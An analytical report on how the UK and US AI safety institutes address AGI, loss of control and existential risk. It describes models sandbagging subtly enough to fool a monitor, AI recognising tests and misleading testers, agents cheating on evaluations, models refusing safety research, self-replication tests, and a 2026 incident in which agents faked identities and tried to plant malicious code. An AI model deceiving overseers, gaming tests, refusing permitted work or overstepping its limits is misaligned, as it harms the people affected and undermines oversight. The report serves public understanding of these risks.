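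This research has a link to Paul Christiano, one of the people in the 2023 controversy. Irving proposed debate in a 2018 paper with Christiano and Dario Amodei, when all three worked at OpenAI. The Alignment Team also directed researchers to open problems set by ARC, the centre Christiano founded. His ideas therefore continued to influence the institute after he moved to the American one. The evidence for this is stronger than anything the press found about his seat on the advisory board. But that influence was on technical research, and a mathematician can check a proof about debate without sharing Christiano's philosophy or forecasts.

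In the summer of 2025, the institute and other funders opened the Alignment Project to fund more of this work. Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme to Tackle Risks* (2025) put the budget at over £15 million, with grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The fields included cryptography, computational complexity and cognitive science. The Alignment Team had written that it wanted to recruit experts not yet working on alignment, which would also bring in people from outside the small community critics considered too insular. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026) announced it was funding 60 projects. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes the purpose as research on risks such as "unintended autonomous behaviour or potential loss of control".

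Judging by the published evidence, the institute's work on loss of control grew after the renaming. It had tested models for autonomous abilities since 2024, and by mid-2025 it also had a control team, an alignment team and a grant programme. Some work on society continued too, with an agenda that covers manipulation by AI, overreliance on it and labour-market disruption, but not discrimination.

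The agenda is an incomplete record of the AI Security Institute's views. It omits details of research on dangerous science, and the institute wrote that it could not publish the full scope of its methods because the work was sensitive. Until late 2025, the institute shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. Ministers may therefore have heard franker statements about AGI than the public did.

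### The 2025 Trends Report

The AI Security Institute's plainest statement about AGI is in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. The report is the institute's first broad summary of its test results and draws on two years of tests of more than 30 advanced models. The institute wrote that it is "plausible" that progress in the coming years will lead to "capabilities widely acknowledged as Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)" or to AI that is transformative in some other way. The report's glossary defines AGI in the usual way.

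The statement is cautious. It gives no date or probability, and it uses the phrase "widely acknowledged", which leaves others to decide when AGI has arrived. The institute also told readers not to treat the report as a forecast. Still, a government body had told the public, based on its own measurements, that AGI might be only years away. In late 2023 the best models almost never completed software tasks that would take a person an hour or more. By mid-2025 they succeeded more than 40 per cent of the time. In cybersecurity, the length of task that models could complete was doubling about every eight months.

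A chapter on loss of control described the worst case as "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over advanced AI systems". The institute noted that many experts considered this possibility uncertain but severe enough to warrant close attention. It gave results for two abilities that an AI system might need to escape human control.

One is self-replication. To spread across the internet, an AI system would have to get money and computing power, obtain a copy of its own weights, install them on another machine and keep them running there. The institute split this into simpler tasks, such as passing an identity check at a financial service or buying computing power from a cloud provider. It ran 11 of its 20 evaluations, repeating each task ten times for each model. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, while two models in summer 2025 exceeded 60 per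 cent.

Those numbers do not mean a model had a 60 per cent chance of escaping, because the tasks were simplified and a real attempt would require a model to complete many of them in sequence without anyone noticing. Models did best at the early steps and struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and stay there. The institute thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The tests measured what models could do when asked, and the institute had no evidence that any had tried to replicate spontaneously.

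The other ability is sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. A model that hid its abilities could make every other result in the report unreliable. The institute confirmed that models could sandbag when told to, sometimes subtly enough to fool an automated monitor. To find out whether they also did it unprompted, the institute had a monitor search more than 2,700 transcripts of earlier tests for signs that a model meant to underperform. The monitor found none, though in a few cases a model noticed it was being tested and behaved differently. The institute acknowledged that models might sandbag in ways its monitor could not detect.

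The AI Security Institute's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes tests of whether three of Anthropic's Claude models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. The institute confirmed no cases of sabotage, but some of the models often refused to do the research.

The table shows how the vocabulary changed in these documents and in the ministers' statements about the renaming.

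| Date | Document | AGI or superintelligence | Existential risk | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 September 2023 | Frontier AI Taskforce, first progress report | Absent | Absent | Absent; "catastrophic risks" describes a partner's work |
| 30 October 2023 | Frontier AI Taskforce, second progress report | AGI, in a recruit's job history | Absent | A subject for research and a summit demonstration |
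| November 2023 | DSIT, founding paper | Absent | Only "existential upsides" | One of four areas for early tests |
| 5 February 2024 | Hogarth, third progress report | AGI, in a recruit's biography | Absent | Phrase absent; tests of "autonomous systems" |
| 9 February 2024 | AI Safety Institute, approach to evaluations | Absent | Absent | A possible result of using autonomous agents |
| 14 February 2025 | UK government, renaming announcement | Absent | Absent | Absent |
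| 24 February 2025 | Kyle, letter to Onwurah | Absent | Absent | Phrase absent; risks "from the models themselves" |
| 6 May 2025 | AI Security Institute, research agenda | Both, as levels that safety methods must handle | Absent | A main subject of research |
| May 2025 | *UK AISI’s Alignment Team* | Both, in the same sense | Absent | AI that is "not under human control" |
| December 2025 | AI Security Institute, Trends Report | AGI, as plausible in the coming years | Absent | A full chapter |

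The absence of the phrase "existential risk" matters less than it may seem, because the founding paper's "catastrophic and permanent consequences" and the Trends Report's "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control" express much of the same idea. But "loss of control" describes an event that researchers can break into parts and test, whereas "existential risk" describes an outcome for humanity and is closely associated with longtermism.

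### The International AI Safety Report

The institute also provides the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence on advanced AI written by independent experts. Governments agreed at Bletchley to commission the review, and Britain asked Bengio to chair it. More than 100 experts contribute, and more than 30 governments have nominated people to its advisory panel, according to Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*. The experts decide what goes into the report and do not recommend policies.

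This arrangement lets a government help publish alarming findings without adopting them. The Australian Government's *First key update* summarised the first of two updates in 2025, which included research suggesting that AI systems may recognise a test and mislead the people running it. If a British minister had announced this, reporters would have asked what the government was going to do about it, but the experts could leave that question to others. The second update, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), recorded that at least 12 companies had published plans for managing the risks of their most powerful models, more than twice as many as a year earlier.

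The second annual International AI Safety Report came out in February 2026. The experts divided the risks into three categories, malicious use, malfunctions (AI behaving in unintended ways) and wider effects on society, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* quotes Bengio as writing of "daunting challenges". The report's senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned about extinction, and the economist Daron Acemoglu.

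Ministers can cite Bengio's report when they want to raise a danger on someone else's authority. Kyle did this in February 2025, when he attributed the warning about risks "from the models themselves" to the report. But governments can also praise the evidence and then do nothing, because nobody has asked them to do anything specific.

The experts are also less separate from the institute than the arrangement suggests. Institute staff run the secretariat, and Bengio has been one of the institute's external advisers. The UK government labels the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) an "Independent report" on its website, but it gives the same label to Hogarth's progress reports on the body he chaired. The range of experts and nominating countries is better evidence of the report's independence than the label.

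### The 2026 test that reached real people

On 28 July 2026 the institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a cybersecurity test. According to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026), AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. The testers had given the agents internet access and turned off some safety filters to see what they could do.

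*AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reported that the agents came from Anthropic and OpenAI. They had tried to insert malicious code into an open-source software project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer. *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident* (Liu and Gold, 2026) attributed the deception to Anthropic's most advanced model, Claude Mythos 5. The institute said that no harm had resulted.

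MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) quoted the institute as seeing "a shift in the risk landscape". Most of the institute's earlier work had dealt with people who misuse AI. It changed its testing procedures after it watched agents go beyond their instructions and harass a stranger. It said it was examining the incident as a problem of both cybersecurity and alignment.

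The incident changed the evidence because Mythos 5 deceived people in the real world in pursuit of a task, one of the behaviours that in 2023 DSIT had wanted the institute to watch for. Seven months before the incident, the institute had reported that models showed no sign of spontaneous sandbagging or self-replication, and Mythos 5 did neither. The institute discovered the incident and was able to investigate it, so it was not an example of irreversible loss of control. The permissive settings also make it a poor guide to how often such incidents happen with ordinary products.

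### The institute under Andy Burnham

When Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, he inherited an AI Security Institute with considerable standing abroad. Cavanaugh and Singer reported that it was the only body outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. The institute began inside DSIT but now describes itself as part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister.

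In the week Burnham took office, Kanishka Narayan, the newly promoted minister for AI, warned that countries had only "a narrow window" to shape AI before it shaped them. He was referring to national influence, not to AI escaping human control.

Cavanaugh and Singer thought it unclear whether, and on what terms, Britain would have access to the most advanced AI, which a few American and Chinese companies develop. They considered the institute's early access to models useful for national security and economic growth, and noted that a British industry employing more than 12,500 people had grown up around the institute's work. The institute still depends on the companies to let it test their models.

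## What has the US institute said about AGI?

The US institute has not discussed AGI or existential risk when setting out the purpose and scope of its main publications. From 2024 to mid-2026 it wrote about particular AI abilities, such as finding flaws in software, and about people who might misuse them. It came closest to discussing loss of control in October 2026, when it published advice on AI agents that act without instructions. By then its name included "Super Intelligence", but only because President Trump had made that the federal term for all AI.

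### Guidance on misuse, 2024 and 2025

In May 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce announced a strategic vision for the institute with two core principles, "that beneficial AI depends on AI safety" and "that AI safety depends on science". The department also presented safety as good for business, because "safety fosters innovation". These principles left unclear whether the institute was mainly worried about biased hiring software, bioweapons or AI escaping human control.

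Two months later, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guide for AI companies, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), was more specific. It addressed the risk that people will deliberately use a model to do harm, including through weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and sexual images of children.

Under this guidance, a company starts with a list of "threat profiles". Each profile describes a dangerous ability, the kind of person who might use it, and the harmful task that person would attempt. The company estimates how much its model would help compared with other tools the person could get. It predicts the model's abilities before building it, based on similar models, and decides how much risk is unacceptable. If a profile described a criminal gang trying to shut down a hospital's computers, the company would ask whether the model made the attack cheaper, or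 made it possible for gangs that could not have managed it before.

Each profile must describe a "threat actor", meaning a malicious human, so the method would not cover an AI system that deceived its operators without anyone asking it to.

This gap is surprising, because the institute took its definition of the models from President Biden's 2023 executive order. The order listed three kinds of dangerous ability: help with weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyberattacks, and "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The institute quoted all three, but its guidance mostly suits the first two.

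The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligent AI, responded to the US institute's draft guidance on misuse in *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). It praised the draft but noted that developers would also need guidance on accidents and on misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend.

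The U.S. AI Safety Institute's second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, published in January 2025, did not fill the gap. It added long appendices on chemical, biological and cyber misuse, and a footnote stating that the guidance did not cover "accidental AI harms to public safety". It no longer named bias, discrimination and hallucination, which the first draft had listed among the important risks it was leaving to other guidance. The institute narrowed its guidance while Gina Raimondo was still commerce secretary, before Trump's officials arrived.

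There was a reasonable case for starting with misuse. The institute listed seven unsolved problems in measuring even that. For example, a cheap early test may suggest that a model is dangerous, but a more realistic test may not confirm it. The institute did not publish a companion guide on accidents while Biden was in office. Soon after returning to the presidency, Trump rescinded Biden's order, including the definition that mentioned the evasion of human control.

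### The joint test of OpenAI's o1

In December 2024 the American and British institutes, then called US AISI and UK AISI, published a joint pre-release test of OpenAI's o1 model (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They examined its abilities in biology, cybersecurity, and software and AI development. Each ran its own tests, and they shared their first findings with OpenAI before the release.

The US institute tested cybersecurity skills with 40 puzzles from professional hacking competitions, giving each model ten attempts at every puzzle. o1 solved 45 per cent of the puzzles at least once, while the best of the other models solved 35 per cent. Specialists from the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) read the transcripts and commented on how realistic the puzzles were.

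The UK institute used 47 challenges, most of them unpublished, and got a different result. On tasks that a technical person could do without special training, o1 solved 79 per cent and the best comparison model solved 90 per cent. On tasks at the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, both solved 46 per cent. Whether o1 was ahead depended on the test, even though a computer can check every answer in this field.

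The tests of AI development have some bearing on AGI, because DSIT had already raised the possibility of AI helping to build more powerful AI. But the institutes wrote only about measuring "capabilities" in the introduction to their joint report. They warned that the results did not show whether o1 was safe to release and were not enough on their own to judge the size or probability of a risk. The British institute had discussed loss of control in its own paper ten months earlier, but the joint introduction does not mention it.

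### What counts as a "demonstrable" risk?

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* set out CAISI's current mission, including its focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The word "safety" appears in the statement only as part of the institute's old name.

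Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", though the institute's draft guidance had been voluntary.

The department did not define "demonstrable". Its three examples all suit NIST's tradition of measurement, because a laboratory can score a model on relevant tasks. Chris Fall, who directed the institute for three months in 2026, likewise called "rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding frontier AI.

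The mission does not mention loss of control, AI that deceives its developers, accidents or discrimination. Its examples also omit radiological and nuclear weapons, which the institute included in its 2024 guidance. That may be because the institute now leads only unclassified evaluations. The words "such as" allow for other risks, so a staff member who wanted to study deception could argue that the mission covers it.

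It would be a good argument, since the UK institute already tests some of the abilities that an AI system would need to escape control. Testers cannot demonstrate the whole sequence, in which an AI system escapes and people fail to get it back. If "demonstrable" means that someone has shown the entire event, loss of control will not count until it is too late to prevent it. But that standard would also exclude an AI-assisted pandemic.

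The mission does include one kind of deceptive AI, since the institute is to look for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in the AI systems of America's adversaries. A backdoor is a hidden weakness planted deliberately, so the concern is again with human enemies, but the methods for finding one would also help researchers look for covert behaviour that nobody planted.

Staff have studied a related problem under this mission, AI agents that cheat on evaluations. In late 2026 NIST was featuring a post about it from the institute's research blog. Cheating is easy to demonstrate because anyone can read the log of what the agent did. It is also a small, harmless example of a machine reaching its target in a way its makers did not intend, which people who fear loss of control worry about on a larger scale.

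### Threatened cuts and a small budget

The institute barely survived long enough to receive its new mission. In February 2025 its director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced she was leaving. Two weeks later Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, targeting those still in their probationary period, which usually lasts a year. Meyer (2025) pointed out in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* that this included most of the institute's staff, because the institute was so new. He thought it was "effectively done for".

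NIST also had no permanent director at the time. Laurie Locascio, who had welcomed Paul Christiano and his colleagues the year before, had left at the start of January.

The institute's defenders appealed mostly to national security. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, a campaign group, said the country would lose the "eyes and ears" it needed to spot nuclear and biological risks. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the cuts "a gift to China". These arguments were sensible for a Republican administration and did not depend on a belief in AGI.

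The institute was also losing its role in diplomacy. The United States had announced the institute's creation at the Bletchley summit, but the American delegation to the AI summit in Paris that month reportedly included none of the institute's technical staff. Vice-President JD Vance called for less regulation there, and the United States refused to sign the summit's declaration.

Meyer's prediction was wrong. The institute lost people but kept testing. By May 2026 it had signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and renegotiated older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. xAI, Elon Musk's company, had stayed out of the institute's work in 2024. Later in May, the Commerce Department removed the details of the three new agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's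 July 2026 analysis, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

Transformer put the institute's funding that year at about $15 million, made up of its regular $10 million and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. Transformer also reported that the UK institute had almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. The difference showed in the companies' safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which listed several weaknesses found by the UK institute and none found by the US institute. The US institute may still have passed on findings that the companies did not publish.

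Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which wants governments to take AI risk seriously and would probably like the institute to grow. Readers can check the claim about safety documents, but Transformer's account of the institute's influence in Washington relies more on its own reporting. It described the staff as among the strongest technical experts in Washington, but concluded that their tests had mattered little when the administration cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models that summer.

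### Assessments of Chinese models

Under its new mission, the institute used its public assessments mainly to compare Chinese models with American ones. It published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026. The fullest later example is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which evaluates a model that its Chinese developer released for anyone to download.

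The institute found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable such model at its release. It was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. It was about four months behind in cybersecurity. The institute also tested 31 publicly known attacks that try to take control of a model by hiding instructions in emails or documents, and none worked. But GLM-5.2 never refused to help in ten tests of building software exploits, the programs that attackers use to break into systems. It also answered more sensitive questions about biology than the American models did.

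To compare models over time, the institute rates them on a single scale, similar to chess ratings, that combines results from cybersecurity, software, science and mathematics. A gain of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so a model rated 400 points higher would have odds of 10 to 1 and should solve the task about 91 per cent of the time. The institute then plots the ratings of the best American and Chinese models by date.

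That chart is the nearest thing the institute has published to a measurement of progress towards AGI. It covers several kinds of intellectual work, and someone could extend the lines to guess when AI will match people. The institute instead used it to show how far behind China was, in line with its mission. In December 2025, the UK institute used similar evidence of rapid progress to call AGI "plausible" in the coming years.

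### The instruction to stop publishing

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI. Under the order, companies could volunteer to give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before release. It also required the Treasury secretary and the heads of the NSA and CISA to create a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks.

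A week later, on 9 June, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the institute to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised the Journal's account, which relied on unnamed sources. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials behind the instruction. The institute could still test models and share results within the government.

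The reported reason was officials' growing fear that people would misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The White House did not publicly explain the instruction, and its spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI plans. Some officials complained to the Journal that the order gave a new group work that the institute was already doing, so rivalry between departments may have contributed to the instruction.

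Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected in a letter of 26 June to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Budd (2026) asked them to let the institute publish its research "to the extent possible". He accepted that the government had to protect sensitive information, and noted that the order let the NSA's director decide when to share the classified assessments with developers and researchers. His main argument was about China. He wrote that the institute had helped American businesses avoid DeepSeek's models by publicly showing their weaknesses. He did not mention AGI or loss of control. On 30 June his office published the letter with a press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026).

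The halt was only partial. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, a week after the Journal's report, so the institute must have done all its work on the model after receiving the instruction. According to CAISI (2026), the institute finished its assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July. The assessment also includes scores for three American models. On a test of building exploits, Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent, GPT-5.5 41 per cent, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 38 per cent and GLM-5.2 21 per cent. The institute had tested the American models with some of their safeguards turned off, to measure their full capabilities.

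This is hard to reconcile with a strict policy of secrecy on security grounds. An attacker would gain more from learning that a free Chinese model never refused to build exploits than from seeing a score for an American model that the public could not use. Officials may have made an exception for Chinese models because warning people about them serves American interests, as Budd had argued three weeks earlier. No public evidence shows that his letter changed their minds.

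The institute also kept publishing documents about methods. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the draft guidance on uplift in November. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried on 8 November, was therefore too broad in saying that the institute had "stopped publishing its research". The AP also reported that Congress had begun asking in August why the safety reports had stopped. Most likely, the institute can publish methods and at least one comparison with a Chinese rival, but has mostly stopped issuing reports on how safe particular models are.

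### Closer to the White House

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three of the institute's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The officials' names were not public. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department and wanted the institute's leaders closer to the people making decisions about AI.

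A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the institute. If that is right, the arrangement dates from about April, when the White House reportedly removed Collin Burns. That would mean Cairncross already shared responsibility for the institute when he told it to stop publishing.

This account fits the informal reporting line that the Associated Press described in November, citing two former officials. Critics feared that the administration could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the institute more attention and money.

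An official who works near the president can warn him directly if a model behaves dangerously, and may be more useful there than in a NIST laboratory. But the same official would find it awkward to publish a warning about loss of control under a president who had called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax.

### "Super Intelligence" as the federal term for AI

On 29 September 2026, after a White House meeting with technology executives, Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The previous week he had told the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and the first won 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes.

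*Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order gives super intelligence, or SI, the same definition that US law already gives AI. Agencies must use the new terms in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents, but existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt. The order gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a definition for Congress and advise whether it should replace the one in the statute.

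NIST changed the title of its general web page on AI to "Super intelligence" the next day. The page dates from 2017 and still links to the agency's "AI Risk Management Framework". The institute copied its 2025 mission on to its own page but replaced "AI" with "SI", so it now studies "SI capabilities that may pose risks to national security".

The term "SI", for super intelligence, fits other documents less well. In November NIST (2026) released a draft "SI Report" on adversarial machine learning, the study of how attackers fool or corrupt AI systems. Much of that field concerns ordinary programs, such as an image classifier that mistakes one object for another after someone alters a few pixels. NIST also published the findings of a workshop on AI incidents as *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), although the workshop took place in May, four months before the order. Giella reported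 that by December the change was confusing federal agencies.

The change also makes it harder to discuss superintelligence in the older sense of something beyond human ability. The old word and the new term, "super intelligence," differ only by a space in writing and sound the same in speech. If a NIST scientist wrote, "Superintelligence does not exist, but several companies are trying to build it," the first half would be false in the government's vocabulary, because every chatbot is a super intelligence, and the second half would be trivial.

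The UK institute has written of keeping AI systems honest "as they scale past AGI to superintelligence". In US federal language, an official would have to describe this as SI systems becoming superintelligence. "Artificial general intelligence" is also a problem because it contains "artificial", the word the president wants agencies to drop. Officials can still describe the idea at length, for example as "SI systems that exceed people at most intellectual work", but it is harder to discuss without a short name. A member of Congress who searches government documents for "super intelligence" will also now find everything from chatbots to image classifiers.

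Trump's stated reason for the change was that the old name undersold the technology, and there is no sign that he meant to prevent discussion of AGI. Kratsios's definition could restore the distinction by reserving a separate term for systems beyond human ability. If he defined super intelligence itself that way, the institute would be named after machines that nobody has built.

### "SI control incidents"

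The institute's clearest passage on AI that escapes control appears in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which gives voluntary advice to companies that train or test advanced AI agents. The institute published it with the NSA and CISA in October 2026, about two weeks after the naming order. Agents from OpenAI had already broken into real systems that summer.

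The agencies defined an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits their operator has set, whether to define the task or to ensure human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take the actions. The institute's earlier guidance on misuse, by contrast, covered only cases involving a malicious human.

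The advice consists of ten practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Companies should watch for unexpected activity and protect their monitoring tools. If something goes wrong, they should keep the evidence, shut the activity down, and strengthen containment before letting the agent resume. They should then tell the people affected, notify the government and share information publicly. The institute recommended this public sharing four months after officials had told it to stop publishing its own reports on models.

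A control incident is much smaller than the loss of control that longtermists fear. An operator can discover it, stop it and start again, whereas the UK institute's worst case was "catastrophic, irreversible". The two are still related, because an agent that evades its operator's limits does briefly, and on a small scale, what an uncontrollable system would do permanently. The agencies described the danger in computer-security terms, without mentioning AGI or extinction or making any forecast. They published this within weeks of the administration's campaign against effective altruism, so officials could evidently still write about the subject in those terms.

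The table compares the parts of each document that set out its purpose, scope or definitions.

| Date | Document | AGI or superintelligence | Existential risk | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Strategic vision, core principles | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| July 2024 | Misuse guidance, first draft | Absent | Absent | "Evasion of human control", in a definition taken from Biden's order |
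| December 2024 | Joint test of o1 with the UK institute | Absent | Absent | Absent; tests of AI development |
| January 2025 | Misuse guidance, second draft | Absent | Absent | Same definition; accidental harms excluded |
| June 2025 | CAISI mission | Absent | Absent | Absent; "covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' AI |
| July 2026 | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| October 2026 | Advice on incidents, with the NSA and CISA | "Super intelligence", meaning AI | Absent | "SI control incident" |
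| November 2026 | Mission under the name CAISSI | "Super Intelligence", meaning AI | Absent | Absent; same wording as in 2025 |

### What former staff have said

No former institute staff member appears to have said publicly that they were told to avoid the terms "AGI" or "existential risk", or that they chose to. When Kelly left in February 2025, she praised her colleagues' expertise and looked forward to their work on "the science of AI safety", but did not mention any limits on what they could write.

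The two former officials who described the new reporting line to the Associated Press asked for anonymity to protect current staff from repercussions. They evidently thought it risky to discuss the institute's affairs, but the AP's report does not quote them on the institute's vocabulary.

Christiano has spoken most openly about losing control of AI, but he gave his 2026 forecasts in his own name. The institute has never published any such forecast under either president.
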